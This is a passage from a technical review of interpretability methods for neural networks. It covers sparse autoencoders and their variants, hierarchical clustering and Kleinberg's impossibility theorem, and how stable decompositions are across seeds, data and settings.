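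Requiring one concept per feature can never make the best SAE more efficient, since it only removes options. To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts have directions at right angles and are either fully present or absent, and that features are simple sums of concepts. An SAE with one concept per feature then obeys

average error + average active features = average number of concepts present.

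Leaving a concept out saves one active feature whenever the concept occurs, but adds one unit of error. Suppose two concepts always occur together, on 20 per cent of inputs. Reconstructing them without error takes an average of 0.4 active features per input if each concept has its own feature, but only 0.2 if one feature represents both. How much a shorter description mixes concepts therefore depends on both the network and which concepts occur together in the data.

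### Whether a criterion finds the number of parts

More data cannot show which code is right. In the animal example, each set of features describes the inputs exactly, and the choice between them rests on whether the code lets one feature depend on another. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as a foundation for interpretability, but acknowledges that it allows subjective priors. It adds that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model human readers poorly. A description can be short because it is hard to decode. Bushnaq and colleagues note that researchers want a short description of the network's computation, but the method shortens the description of the weights the network uses, which is only a proxy.

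A criterion therefore cannot determine the number of parts in a network until the researcher decides what makes a good description. After that, the data constrain the answer, sometimes so strongly that the details of the decision hardly matter. Suppose that k = 1,024, all subcomponents are equally common, and every pair is active together either less than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the time. Ignoring the small saving on names, the same pairs should merge for any α between about 0.6 and 45, a more than seventyfold range. The number of groups would then be good evidence about the network. If most pairs are instead active together between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, small changes in α will change the groups, and their number will mainly reflect the researcher's preference. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report which of these cases their language model resembles.

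## Hierarchies instead of a single level

Hierarchical clustering returns a tree that contains every level of granularity, so there is no need to choose a single number of parts. The usual way to build the tree is agglomerative clustering, which starts from single elements and merges them.

### How merging builds a tree

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put every element in its own group.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of groups.
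3. Merge the two closest groups and record the distance at which they merged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one group remains.

A dendrogram is a drawing of the result in which each merge appears as a join between two branches, at a height equal to the recorded distance. The lower the cut across the drawing, the more groups result. Bushnaq and colleagues merge subcomponents in much the same way, but with some randomness and with description length instead of distance.

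Step 2 needs a linkage rule, which extends the distance between elements to a distance between groups. Single linkage uses the distance between the two closest members. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group. Ward linkage uses the amount by which a merge would increase the total squared distance between elements and the average of their group. For groups X and Y with n and m members, this increase is

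nm/(n + m) × ‖average of X − average of Y‖².

Suppose five neurons, A to E, lie on a line at positions 0, 3, 7, 12 and 18. The three rules build three different trees.

| Merge | Single linkage | Average linkage | Ward linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B} at 3 | {A, B} at 3 | {A, B} at 4.5 |
| 2 | {A, B, C} at 4 | {C, D} at 5 | {C, D} at 12.5 |
| 3 | {A, B, C, D} at 5 | {A, B, C, D} at 8 | {C, D, E} at 48.2 |
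| 4 | all five at 6 | all five at 12.5 | all five at 140.8 |

Single linkage joins two groups if they have one close pair of neurons, so it adds the neurons one by one. At the third merge, average linkage joins the two pairs because they are 8 apart, while E is 8.5 from {C, D}. Ward linkage weights the squared distance by group size, which gives 48.2 for adding E to {C, D} and 64 for joining the pairs, so it adds E.

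With a tree, the number of groups k can be chosen later, but the linkage rule has already limited the groupings available at each k. With two groups, single and average linkage both give {A, B, C, D} and {E}, while Ward linkage gives {A, B} and {C, D, E}. With three groups, average and Ward linkage agree and single linkage differs. Most uses of a decomposition, such as ablating groups one at a time, still require cutting the tree.

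### Why no flat method meets three simple requirements

A flat method takes a table of distances and returns one hard partition. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no flat method can meet three requirements that each seem reasonable:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the groups. Measuring in inches instead of centimetres, for example, should make no difference.
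- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it. There must be distances for which the five neurons form {A, E}, {B} and {C, D}, for example.
- Consistency: the groups stay the same if distances within them shrink and distances between them grow. If a method returns {A, B} and {C, D, E}, it must return them again after A and B move closer together and further from the rest.

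A clustering method can satisfy any two of the requirements at once. *Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering* (Strazzeri and Sánchez-García, 2018) points out that Kleinberg showed this with three versions of single linkage. Applying three rules for when to stop merging to the five neurons illustrates the conflict.

| Stopping rule | Requirement it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
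| Stop at two groups | Richness | No distances can produce three groups |
| Merge only across gaps below 5 | Scale invariance | The result is {A, B, C}, {D}, {E}, but doubling all distances leaves every neuron alone |
| Merge only across gaps below a quarter of the largest distance | Consistency | The result is {A, B, C}, {D}, {E}, but moving E out to 100 raises the limit from 4.5 to 25, and D joins the first group |

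A short argument shows why the three requirements cannot all hold. By richness, there are distances d₁ for which all the elements form one group, and distances d₂ for which each element is in its own group. Multiplying d₂ by a small enough positive number makes every distance smaller than its counterpart in d₁. By scale invariance, each element must still be in its own group. But moving the members of the single group under d₁ closer together can produce the same distances, so by consistency the elements must still form one group.

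Excluding these two extreme partitions does not remove the problem. Kleinberg proved that a scale-invariant and consistent method can never return two partitions where one subdivides the other.

Critics usually reject the consistency requirement. Suppose a method puts A, B, C and D in one group. If A and B then move very close together, as do C and D, two groups may describe the neurons better, but consistency requires the method to keep them in one. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García weaken the requirement so that it applies only when equal distances within groups shrink equally, which excludes changes that tighten only selected subgroups. They construct a flat method that meets this weaker version and the other two requirements.

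### Many trees meet the requirements

A tree can keep the old group and add the new subgroups inside it. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues used this to avoid Kleinberg's result in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026). They keep scale invariance and adapt richness and consistency to methods that return a tree without merge heights. Richness requires that, for every partition, some distances produce a tree containing all its groups. Consistency requires that if a tree contains all the groups of a partition, they remain in it when distances within them shrink and distances between them grow, even if the rest of the tree changes. They also require that relabelling the elements changes only the labels in the tree.

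The argument against flat methods no longer works, because every tree contains both the group of all elements and each element alone.

Single linkage meets all the requirements if it merges tied groups at the same time. Average and Ward linkage do not. In the example, suppose the distances among A, B and C all shrink to 1 and nothing else changes. (The neurons no longer fit on a line, but the requirements cover any table of distances.) Single linkage still joins D to C at 5, before E joins at 6. But D's average distance to A, B and C is 8.7 and its distance to E is 6, so average linkage merges D with E. The group {A, B, C, D} disappears from the average-linkage tree, although its members have only moved closer together.

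Another way to meet the requirements is to accept a group only if its largest internal distance is less than η times its smallest distance to an outsider. Each η above 0 and up to 1 defines a different method, so there are uncountably many. On the original five positions, apart from the single neurons and the whole set, η = 1 accepts only {A, B}, whose internal distance is 3 and whose nearest outsider is 4 away. η = 0.5 accepts no such intermediate group, whereas single linkage returns three.

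One tree could hold all the groups in that example, but Kuroda and colleagues also found uncountably many methods that conflict with each other. For any two of these, there are distances on which a group from one method partly overlaps a group from the other, so no tree can contain both groups. No method can therefore return all the groups that the others return.

Each method has a margin of separation beyond which it always reports a group. Any finite set of methods therefore agrees on groups separated from everything else by more than the largest of their margins. But no single margin works for every method, because η can be arbitrarily small.

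The result shows that Kleinberg's contradiction comes from requiring a single level. It does not determine which tree is right for a network or how to measure the distance between two neurons. It also does not help with choosing where to cut the tree, because a tree followed by a rule for cutting it is a flat method, and Kleinberg's theorem applies to flat methods.

### A hierarchy of units in small networks

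Watanabe began using trees after working with flat decompositions, whose results could change greatly with the number of clusters. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) describes each hidden unit by its correlations with every input and output of the network. Each unit has 206 correlations in a network that recognises ten digits from images of 14 × 14 pixels. Unlike the non-negative effects in the factorisation by Watanabe and colleagues, correlations show whether a unit rises or falls with an input or output.

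The method treats two units as having the same role if their lists of correlations are identical except for sign. It therefore flips the signs of some lists to make the lists as similar as possible, then merges the units into clusters by Ward linkage. The average list of each cluster describes its role.

Watanabe cut the tree for the digit network at 4, 8 and 16 clusters. One of the four largest clusters correlated positively with the outputs for 2 and 6 and negatively with those for 0, 4 and 9. At the next level it divided into three. One part mainly affected 5 and 6, another mainly affected 2, and the third correlated negatively with 4 and 9. The larger cluster had therefore combined units that affected different outputs. Splitting the cluster for 2 again revealed less, because one part kept nearly the same role and the other correlated only weakly with every output.

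A second network predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months of prices. At the three-cluster level, the clusters had similar correlations with the outputs but used different inputs. A seasonal cluster, for example, used prices from one month and from one, two and three years earlier. Differences between vegetables appeared lower in the tree, where one subcluster of the seasonal cluster mainly predicted taro prices and a subcluster of another cluster mainly predicted radish prices.

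These levels are useful as a description and show what a flat partition at one k would hide. But the method would also return a complete tree for an untrained network. Watanabe acknowledges that there is no way to determine which merging criterion best represents the network, and that large networks would need a way to select a few levels automatically. Ward linkage also fails the requirements of Kuroda and colleagues.

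### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

SAEs can have levels too. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones, like Russian dolls. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only, the main part of the training loss is

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the chosen sizes m.

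In the main experiment, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activations without the others, which favours general features. Later features can add detail.

This penalizes absorption, which an ordinary SAE does not do. In the earlier example, a general concept has direction *a*, a specific one has direction *b*, and the degree of absorption is δ. On an input *a* + *b*, a small dictionary that has the parent feature but not the child reconstructs only (1 − δ)*a*. Its squared error is 1 + δ², so full absorption doubles the error.

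The protection works only if some dictionary contains the parent without the child. If both are among the first 2,048 features, every reconstruction can use both, and training favors absorption as much as before. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the dictionary sizes at random during training, which can separate any two features, but this scored slightly worse on their tests.

They compared the method with a standard SAE on Gemma 2 2B, using an average of 40 active features per input.

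| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training with five dictionaries took about 50 per cent longer. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42 per cent of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's feature directions and 55 per cent in a standard SAE's, which suggests that fewer of the Matryoshka SAE's features were combinations of others. In models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers know which features describe the board, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did somewhat worse when many features were active.

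Another possible drawback is hedging, which small dictionaries are prone to. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that if an SAE has room for a general feature but not for a specific one that accompanies it, the general feature takes on part of the specific one. Adding a second feature removes the hedging but introduces absorption. The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is narrow by design, so the loss that discourages absorption may encourage hedging.

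The researcher also chooses how many levels there are and how much weight each gets. Using ten dictionaries instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made the language model much worse at predicting text from the reconstructions. Giving the larger dictionaries more weight improved the predictions but also increased absorption. The choice of five levels is therefore a compromise between low absorption and accurate prediction, and is not evidence that Gemma has five levels of concepts.

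### Sparse autoencoders with assigned parents

A Matryoshka SAE orders its features in blocks but does not record which feature is the parent of which. Researchers often infer this from activation coverage, counting one feature as the parent of another if it is active on nearly all the inputs where the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule can pair unrelated features. In GPT-2 Small, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" seemed to be the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words too. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on 20 per cent of tokens, and it covered many narrower features perfectly.

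They therefore also require the directions of both the parent and the child to point towards the direction that best identifies the child's concept. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, estimates this direction. The time feature meets this condition for a feature about Monday but not for the political words.

Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. It arranges the features in two or four layers and gives each feature below the first layer one parent from a higher level of the tree. A child can be active only if its parent is:

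child's activation = its ordinary activation if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise.

The training loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at successive levels, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Since a child with the wrong parent may never become active, training periodically moves inactive children to parents that are often active or that reconstruct their inputs badly.

On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,600 features, Tree SAEs had much less splitting and absorption than a standard SAE, and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than either. However, their rigid structure tends to leave features unused. In one test, reassignment reduced the share of inactive features in one layer from 8 per cent to nearly zero. Cao and colleagues still list a high number of inactive features as a limitation, and some pairs in the tree fail the second condition.

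Tree SAEs found substantially more pairs that passed both conditions than the other SAEs. This shows that the training works as intended. But it is weak evidence about GPT-2, because the gate guarantees that the parent covers the child, and Cao and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that their loss also pushes the parent's direction towards the child's concept.

### Categories that cross each other

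In a tree, two branches cannot share a child. This works for dogs and labradors, where one category contains the other, but not for language and topic, since a text on any topic can be in French or English. Suppose a researcher clusters the activations for French law, French fiction, English law and English fiction. If a change of language moves the activation vector by 3 and a change of topic moves it by 2, at right angles, all three linkage rules first merge the two French texts and the two English ones. The tree then has a French branch and an English branch, but no group for law. If the distances are swapped, the tree has branches for law and fiction, but no group for French. The model represents both properties in either case, but the tree groups the texts only by the property that moves the activations further.

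When a tree splits on one property before another, the second has to appear separately in each branch of the first. Three independent yes-or-no properties define six groups, but a tree that splits on them in turn needs 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. For ten properties, the numbers are 20 and 2,046.

The price network may be a milder case. Its tree divides units first by the months they use and then by vegetable, so units that help to predict the same vegetable can be in different branches. A researcher who wanted all the units for taro would have to collect them from several branches.

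A tree of features is less restrictive than a tree of inputs. In a Tree SAE, "French" and "law" can both be features in the first layer, and a French contract can activate both. But a feature for French legal terms can still have only one parent. If that parent is "French", the tree does not record the connection with "law".

Bussmann and colleagues ran into this problem when they drew trees linking the features of small SAEs to those of larger ones for a model trained on children's stories. Some narrow features matched several broad ones, so the links often did not form a tree. To keep the drawing simple, they linked each feature only to its closest match, which they warn hides some of the structure.

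### Evidence that a hierarchy is in the network

Agglomerative clustering returns a tree for any distances, so the tree itself is not evidence of a hierarchy. The five neurons on a line have steadily growing gaps and no obvious groups, but each linkage rule still produced four merges. If three neurons are equally far from each other, a rule that always merges exactly two groups must pair two of them first, which adds structure that the distances don't contain. Kuroda and colleagues prove that such a rule cannot treat all elements alike.

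A better method would indicate when there is nothing to divide. The rule with the margin η does this when all distances are equal. But at η = 1, shortening one distance by a ten-billionth creates a group, so a smaller η is safer with noisy data.

Arias-Castro and Coda (2024), in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering*, suggest another standard. They treat the data as a sample from a population and ask what tree the population has. A cluster must be a connected region surrounded by regions of lower density, and no cluster may divide a region of constant density. A split within evenly spread points is therefore an artefact. This standard suits activations, because a researcher can always sample more of them by running the network on more text. It is harder to apply to the neurons of one network, because they are already the whole population.

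The distances can also be tested before any clustering. If they come from a tree, the two largest distances among any three elements are equal. Neurons A, B and C fail this test, with distances of 3, 4 and 7. But passing it does not rule out crossing categories. If a change of language moved the activations by 30 and a change of topic by 2, the distances among French law, French fiction and English law would be 2, 30 and about 30.1, so the two largest would be nearly equal.

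Comparing the splits in different branches would show whether topic crosses language. If it does, the step from law to fiction has the same direction in the French branch as in the English one. In a true hierarchy, the lower splits are specific to their branch, just as the difference between a labrador and a poodle has no counterpart among cats. Ablation can also test this. If the split belongs only to the French branch, removing the direction that separates law from fiction in French should not affect English texts.

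SAEs with built-in levels still need a control test on data without a hierarchy. Bussmann and colleagues tested their method on artificial concepts arranged in a tree, and it recovered parent and child concepts that a standard SAE distorted. Repeating the test with independent concepts would show whether the method also produces general and specific features when the data has none. This doubt does not apply to parent features that appear without built-in levels, like those that returned in the largest SAEs of Peng and colleagues, because nothing in the training encouraged them.

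## What stability across settings shows

Researchers often repeat a decomposition with something changed and check whether the same parts return. If they don't, the parts may be accidents of a single run. The same parts can return because of the network's structure or because of something about the method that stayed the same in every run.

| What changes | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Several solutions fit about equally well, or the search did not reach the best one |
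| Sample of data | There was too little data to determine the parts |
| Source of data | The parts depend on the kind of text or image |
| Granularity | The parts depend on how many the researcher asked for |
| Network | The parts are specific to one trained network |

Passing one of these tests is little evidence of passing the others. For example, Ward linkage has no random step, so it returns the same tree for every seed, even on data without groups. A new sample could still change the tree. Peng and colleagues varied dictionary size and the source of the text, and a large share of their features remained after each change.

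### Agreement between partitions

The Rand index is the share of pairs of elements on which two partitions agree, either by putting both elements in one group or by separating them. Unrelated partitions can score well when there are many groups, because both partitions separate most pairs. Two random partitions into 12 equal groups agree on about 85 per cent of all pairs, compared with 50 per cent for two equal groups.

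The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. Of N pairs, suppose that the first partition joins P, the second joins Q, and both join T. If the groups kept their sizes but had random members, T would average PQ/N. The index is

(T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N),

which is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones. The two tied partitions in the six-neuron example have N = 15, P = Q = 7 and T = 3, so their index is −0.07. Two equally good partitions of the same graph can therefore agree slightly less than chance.

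### Agreement between dictionaries

SAE features come in no fixed order, so researchers have to match them before comparing two dictionaries. One-to-one matching pairs each feature aᵢ in the first dictionary with a different feature in the second, and chooses the pairing π that gives the highest average similarity:

max over π of (1/m) Σ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. Mean maximum cosine similarity drops the requirement that partners differ, and takes the closest match for each feature:

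(1/m) Σ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

The mean maximum is never lower than the one-to-one matching score, and it can hide a missing feature. Suppose one dictionary contains two copies of "dog", and the other contains "dog" and "cat" at right angles. Starting from the first dictionary, the mean maximum is 1 because both copies of "dog" have a perfect match. Starting from the second, it is 0.5 because "cat" has no match. One-to-one matching gives 0.5 in both directions.

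An average also doesn't show how the similarities are distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the features are identical and half are unrelated, or that every feature matches moderately well. Counting the features whose similarity is above a threshold separates these cases, but this requires choosing a threshold. A common choice is 0.7, which counts two features as shared even when the angle between them is about 46 degrees.

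Chance affects average similarity more than it affects the number of matches above a high threshold. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.04, so a match above 0.7 is almost never due to chance. But the best match among thousands of random directions is well above zero. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared the vectors of untrained decompositions, the mean maximum similarity was 0.13.

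### Why the most stable number of clusters can be wrong

Researchers also use stability to choose k. The overview *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual procedure:

1. Make several altered versions of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples.
2. Cluster each version into k groups.
3. Compare the results, for example by the share of points whose labels differ after the best relabelling. The average difference is the instability at k.
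4. Repeat for other values of k, and choose the one with the lowest instability.

An example with four groups at the corners of a square shows why this seems sensible. With k = 2 clusters, a horizontal and a vertical cut are equally good, so the result varies between samples. With k = 5, the algorithm has to split one of the four groups, and the choice of group also varies. Only k = 4 gives the same clusters each time.

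Instability tends to rise with k even if the data have no clusters, so some researchers divide it by the instability on data without structure. Von Luxburg writes in her overview that, in her experience, this correction often makes no difference, and that she knows of no thorough comparison of the procedures.

The main theoretical result concerns an ideal version of k-means that always finds the lowest possible error. As the sample grows, this version becomes perfectly stable if there is a single best solution and stays unstable if several tie for best, whether or not k is the right number of clusters.

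In one of von Luxburg's examples, a wrong k looks stable. The data form three well-separated groups of equal size, centred at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). With k = 2, k-means has to merge two of them. Merging two groups of n points whose centres are d apart adds nd²/2 to the total squared error. That is 50n for the top two groups, which are 10 apart, and 98n for the left two, which are 14 apart. Merging the top two therefore gives a clearly lower error, and k-means nearly always did so in the experiment.

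When the top right group had 60 per cent of the points and the others had 20 per cent each, k-means sometimes merged the left two groups instead of the top two. Merging the top two is still better, because it adds 15 to the average squared error per point, while merging the left two adds 19.6. The instability therefore probably came from the random starting centres, which can lead ordinary k-means to a solution that isn't the best.

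Symmetry can cause the reverse error, making the true k look unstable. Suppose the data form two groups, a tiny core and a ring around it, each with half the points. K-means separates two clusters by a straight line, so it cannot separate the core from the ring. Its best solution cuts off an arc of the ring of about 148 degrees and leaves everything else together. Because the ring is symmetrical, the arc can face any direction, and its direction depends on small differences between samples. If two samples give arcs on opposite sides, the clusterings disagree about 41 per cent of the points. The six-neuron example has the same problem, since it contains two true groups but has two tied partitions.

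The ring is hard for k-means because its groups have the wrong shape. For compact, well-separated groups, von Luxburg expects the true k to be stable and larger values to be unstable, provided the starting centres are well chosen. The proof covers only two bell-shaped groups on a line, where k = 3 splits one group in about half the runs and the other in the rest. A k that is too small may give stable or unstable results, so instability is stronger evidence against a value of k than stability is for it.

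These conclusions also assume about ten clusters rather than a hundred. Von Luxburg calls the question of whether a dataset has 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless". Decompositions of language models often have thousands of parts, so this theory is little help in choosing how many to use.

### Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether SAEs find a fixed set of features. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the random starting weights.

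Paulo and Belrose matched the features' encoder directions and decoder directions separately. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared by this measure. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30 per cent were.

The choice of threshold matters less here than it otherwise would, because the similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor matches. The choice of matching method also made little difference.

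Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1 per cent (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. The features must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, with some returning in nearly every run and others in almost none.

Many of the features without a match were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model used this description to predict where the feature would fire and scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear description is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

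Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per input, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

The unmatched features in their result are not necessarily noise. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features tend to lie in subspaces that do return across seeds. The model may determine such a subspace without determining which directions in it count as features. In four dimensions, for example, two sets of perpendicular axes can span the same space even though no axis in one set has a similarity above 0.5 with any axis in the other. At a threshold of 0.7, the two sets would share no features.

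Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction. This would explain why SAEs with different features can reconstruct the activations about equally well.

### How the amount of data affects agreement

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one kind of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction needed far less data than the features to come close to the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have stabilised.

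They also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features if the SAEs have the same objective, the data become representative as they grow, training approaches the best solution, and there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its features. Only the last condition is disputed. If real SAEs disagree, at least one condition has failed, but the disagreement alone does not show whether the cause is the data, the training or the existence of several equally good dictionaries.

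Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on image models and found that changing 5 to 10 per cent of the data caused instability similar to that from changing the seed.

### The case for making consistency a priority

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential test of SAEs. If features change with every run, other researchers cannot replicate an explanation built on them, and someone has to interpret each new dictionary from scratch. Using features to steer a model or remove knowledge from it also assumes that they are well-defined. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and adds that several decompositions may be equally valid.

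Song and colleagues also argue that the instability is partly avoidable. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M and measured the average similarity of decoder directions under one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, reached 0.80. The average was 0.51 for the group of features that fire least often and 0.96 for the group that fire most often. A language model rated the similarity of matched features' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest matches and 1.7 for the worst.

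The 0.80 average is not directly comparable with the other study's 42 per cent, which is a share above a threshold that also involves the encoder. Song and colleagues also chose each SAE's settings to maximise agreement, so 0.80 is the agreement achievable with careful tuning rather than what a typical SAE would reach.

Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs, which penalise the strength of active features, were more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. In the second study, the standard SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered their average stability. The two studies used different models, measures and settings, so neither ranking is secure.

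Tests on artificial data with known features show that an SAE can find the true features even when agreement between runs is low. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 true ones, the true features had matches with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. A high first figure requires only one good match for each true feature, while the second figure also includes the 80 spare features, which can differ from run to run.

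Independent runs can agree on the same distorted feature, because the usual sparsity penalty favours absorption whatever the seed. High agreement therefore doesn't imply that the features are correct. In simulations by Song and colleagues, agreement and accuracy rose together during training, but features were activated at random rather than in hierarchies that encourage absorption.

### Stability gained by constraint

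*Archetypal SAE* makes features more stable by restricting where they can point. An ordinary SAE can place a feature in any direction. Fel and colleagues require the dictionary to have the form

D = WC + Λ.

C contains 32,000 centroids, which k-means computes from the activations before training and which stay fixed after that. Each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each feature is a weighted average of centroids. Λ allows a small deviation from that average, up to a limit the researcher sets.

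The next table compares this method with others on the image model DINOv2, using 2,000 features. Stability is the average similarity under one-to-one matching across four runs.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Archetypal SAE with small deviations | 89.3% | 0.93 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |

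The gain in stability barely worsened reconstruction, which is an advantage for anyone who needs the same features each time. The gain is weaker evidence about the image model, because a method that returned the same dictionary for every network would also have a stability of 1, and using fixed centroids moves a method partway toward that. The published pseudocode also starts each feature at one of the centroids. If the runs use the same centroids, they begin with identical dictionaries, so part of their agreement may come from the shared start.

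Starting from the same random seed may have caused misleading agreement between SAEs before. Another group reported that many features matched between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all those SAEs had started from the same seed, and they suspect that the matches depended on it.

One test would be to compute new centroids for each run, using different images and a different k-means seed. Another would be to shuffle each coordinate of the activations separately, which destroys the relationships between coordinates, and train the SAEs on the shuffled activations. If stability stayed near 0.93 in the second test, most of it would come from the constraint.

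Fel and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing features with something outside the method. They made collages of four objects, ran them through image models and tested how accurately a single feature could detect each kind of object. For DINOv2, the archetypal SAE with small deviations scored 0.94, compared with 0.81 for a TopK SAE and 0.77 for k-means alone. Since k-means did worst, the centroids alone do not explain the improvement.

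They also compared features with the directions that an image classifier uses to recognise its classes. With the constraint, the best-matching feature for a class in the classifier ResNet50 had an average similarity of about 0.6, compared with 0.3 without it. The centroids could partly explain this difference, because a classifier's direction for "rabbit" may lie close to the average activation for rabbits. Still, a perfectly stable SAE could have failed both tests, so the results support its features in a way that stability cannot.

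### Weight decompositions that agree less than transcoders

As capacity grew, the number of active parts stayed steadier in Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition than in transcoders. The two methods compare differently on stability across random seeds, for which the table gives the mean maximum cosine similarity between two runs.

| Parts compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents, output vectors *u* | 0.48 |
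| Subcomponents, input vectors *v* | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, whole rank-one pieces *uv*ᵀ | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Untrained *u* and *v* vectors | 0.13 |
| Untrained rank-one pieces | 0.01 |

The method with the steadier number of parts is therefore not the one whose parts agree best. A method can find a similar number of parts each time even if the parts themselves differ. For example, describing a plane with perpendicular axes always takes two axes, but they can point in different directions each time.

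The similarity of 0.28 for whole pieces is far above chance, which is much lower for whole pieces than for single vectors. The figure is low because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is the product of the similarities of their vectors, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25. If both vectors matched at 0.7, the pieces would match at only 0.49.

The training objective explains much of the gap between subcomponents and transcoders. A transcoder trained layer by layer must reproduce all of an MLP's output, including any part that later layers ignore. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to preserve only the model's final output, as the weight decomposition does, agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.44. An objective that constrains less of the network's internal activity probably allows more solutions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that decomposing weights is inherently less stable than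 decomposing activations.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct decomposition. Neural networks learn well partly because many settings of their weights work, and many decompositions of one network might likewise be equally faithful to its computation. They consider agreement across seeds desirable but less important than faithfulness.

This is possible, but equal faithfulness needs its own evidence. Searches for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents could still disrupt the model badly, so two runs might disagree because both are imperfect. Several tests could help to distinguish these explanations:

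- Compare the losses of many runs. If the runs with the lowest losses also agree best, the disagreement comes from incomplete training. If agreement stays low among equally good runs, several solutions are more likely.
- On each input, add up the important subcomponents in each matrix and compare the sums between runs. Two decompositions could divide the same used weights differently and still give similar sums.
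- Find the subcomponents that each run identifies for one behaviour, such as closing brackets, and ablate them on new inputs. Equally faithful decompositions should correctly predict the effects of each other's ablations.
- Repeat the comparison on small networks with known mechanisms. If runs recover the same mechanisms there but not in a language model, the low agreement is not a general property of the method.

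The reply would be convincing if the sums and ablations agreed across settings while the individual pieces did not. Researchers could then rely on conclusions about the whole set of weights used for a behaviour, but not on a count or description of the individual pieces.

### Clusters that persist in larger networks

Different networks are also hard to compare because their neurons and weights do not correspond. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by grouping tokens in context instead, since every model can process them. They measured how each attention head of Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, responds to each of 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text.

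The measure, called susceptibility, comes from many slightly altered versions of the trained weights w. For a head C and a token y after the context x, it is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)].

Here φ_C is a quantity describing the head, ℓ_xy is the model's loss on that token and L is its average loss. The susceptibility measures how changes in the head go together with changes in the prediction of that token, compared with predictions in general. Each token then has a list of susceptibilities, one per head, and tokens with similar lists may depend on similar mechanisms.

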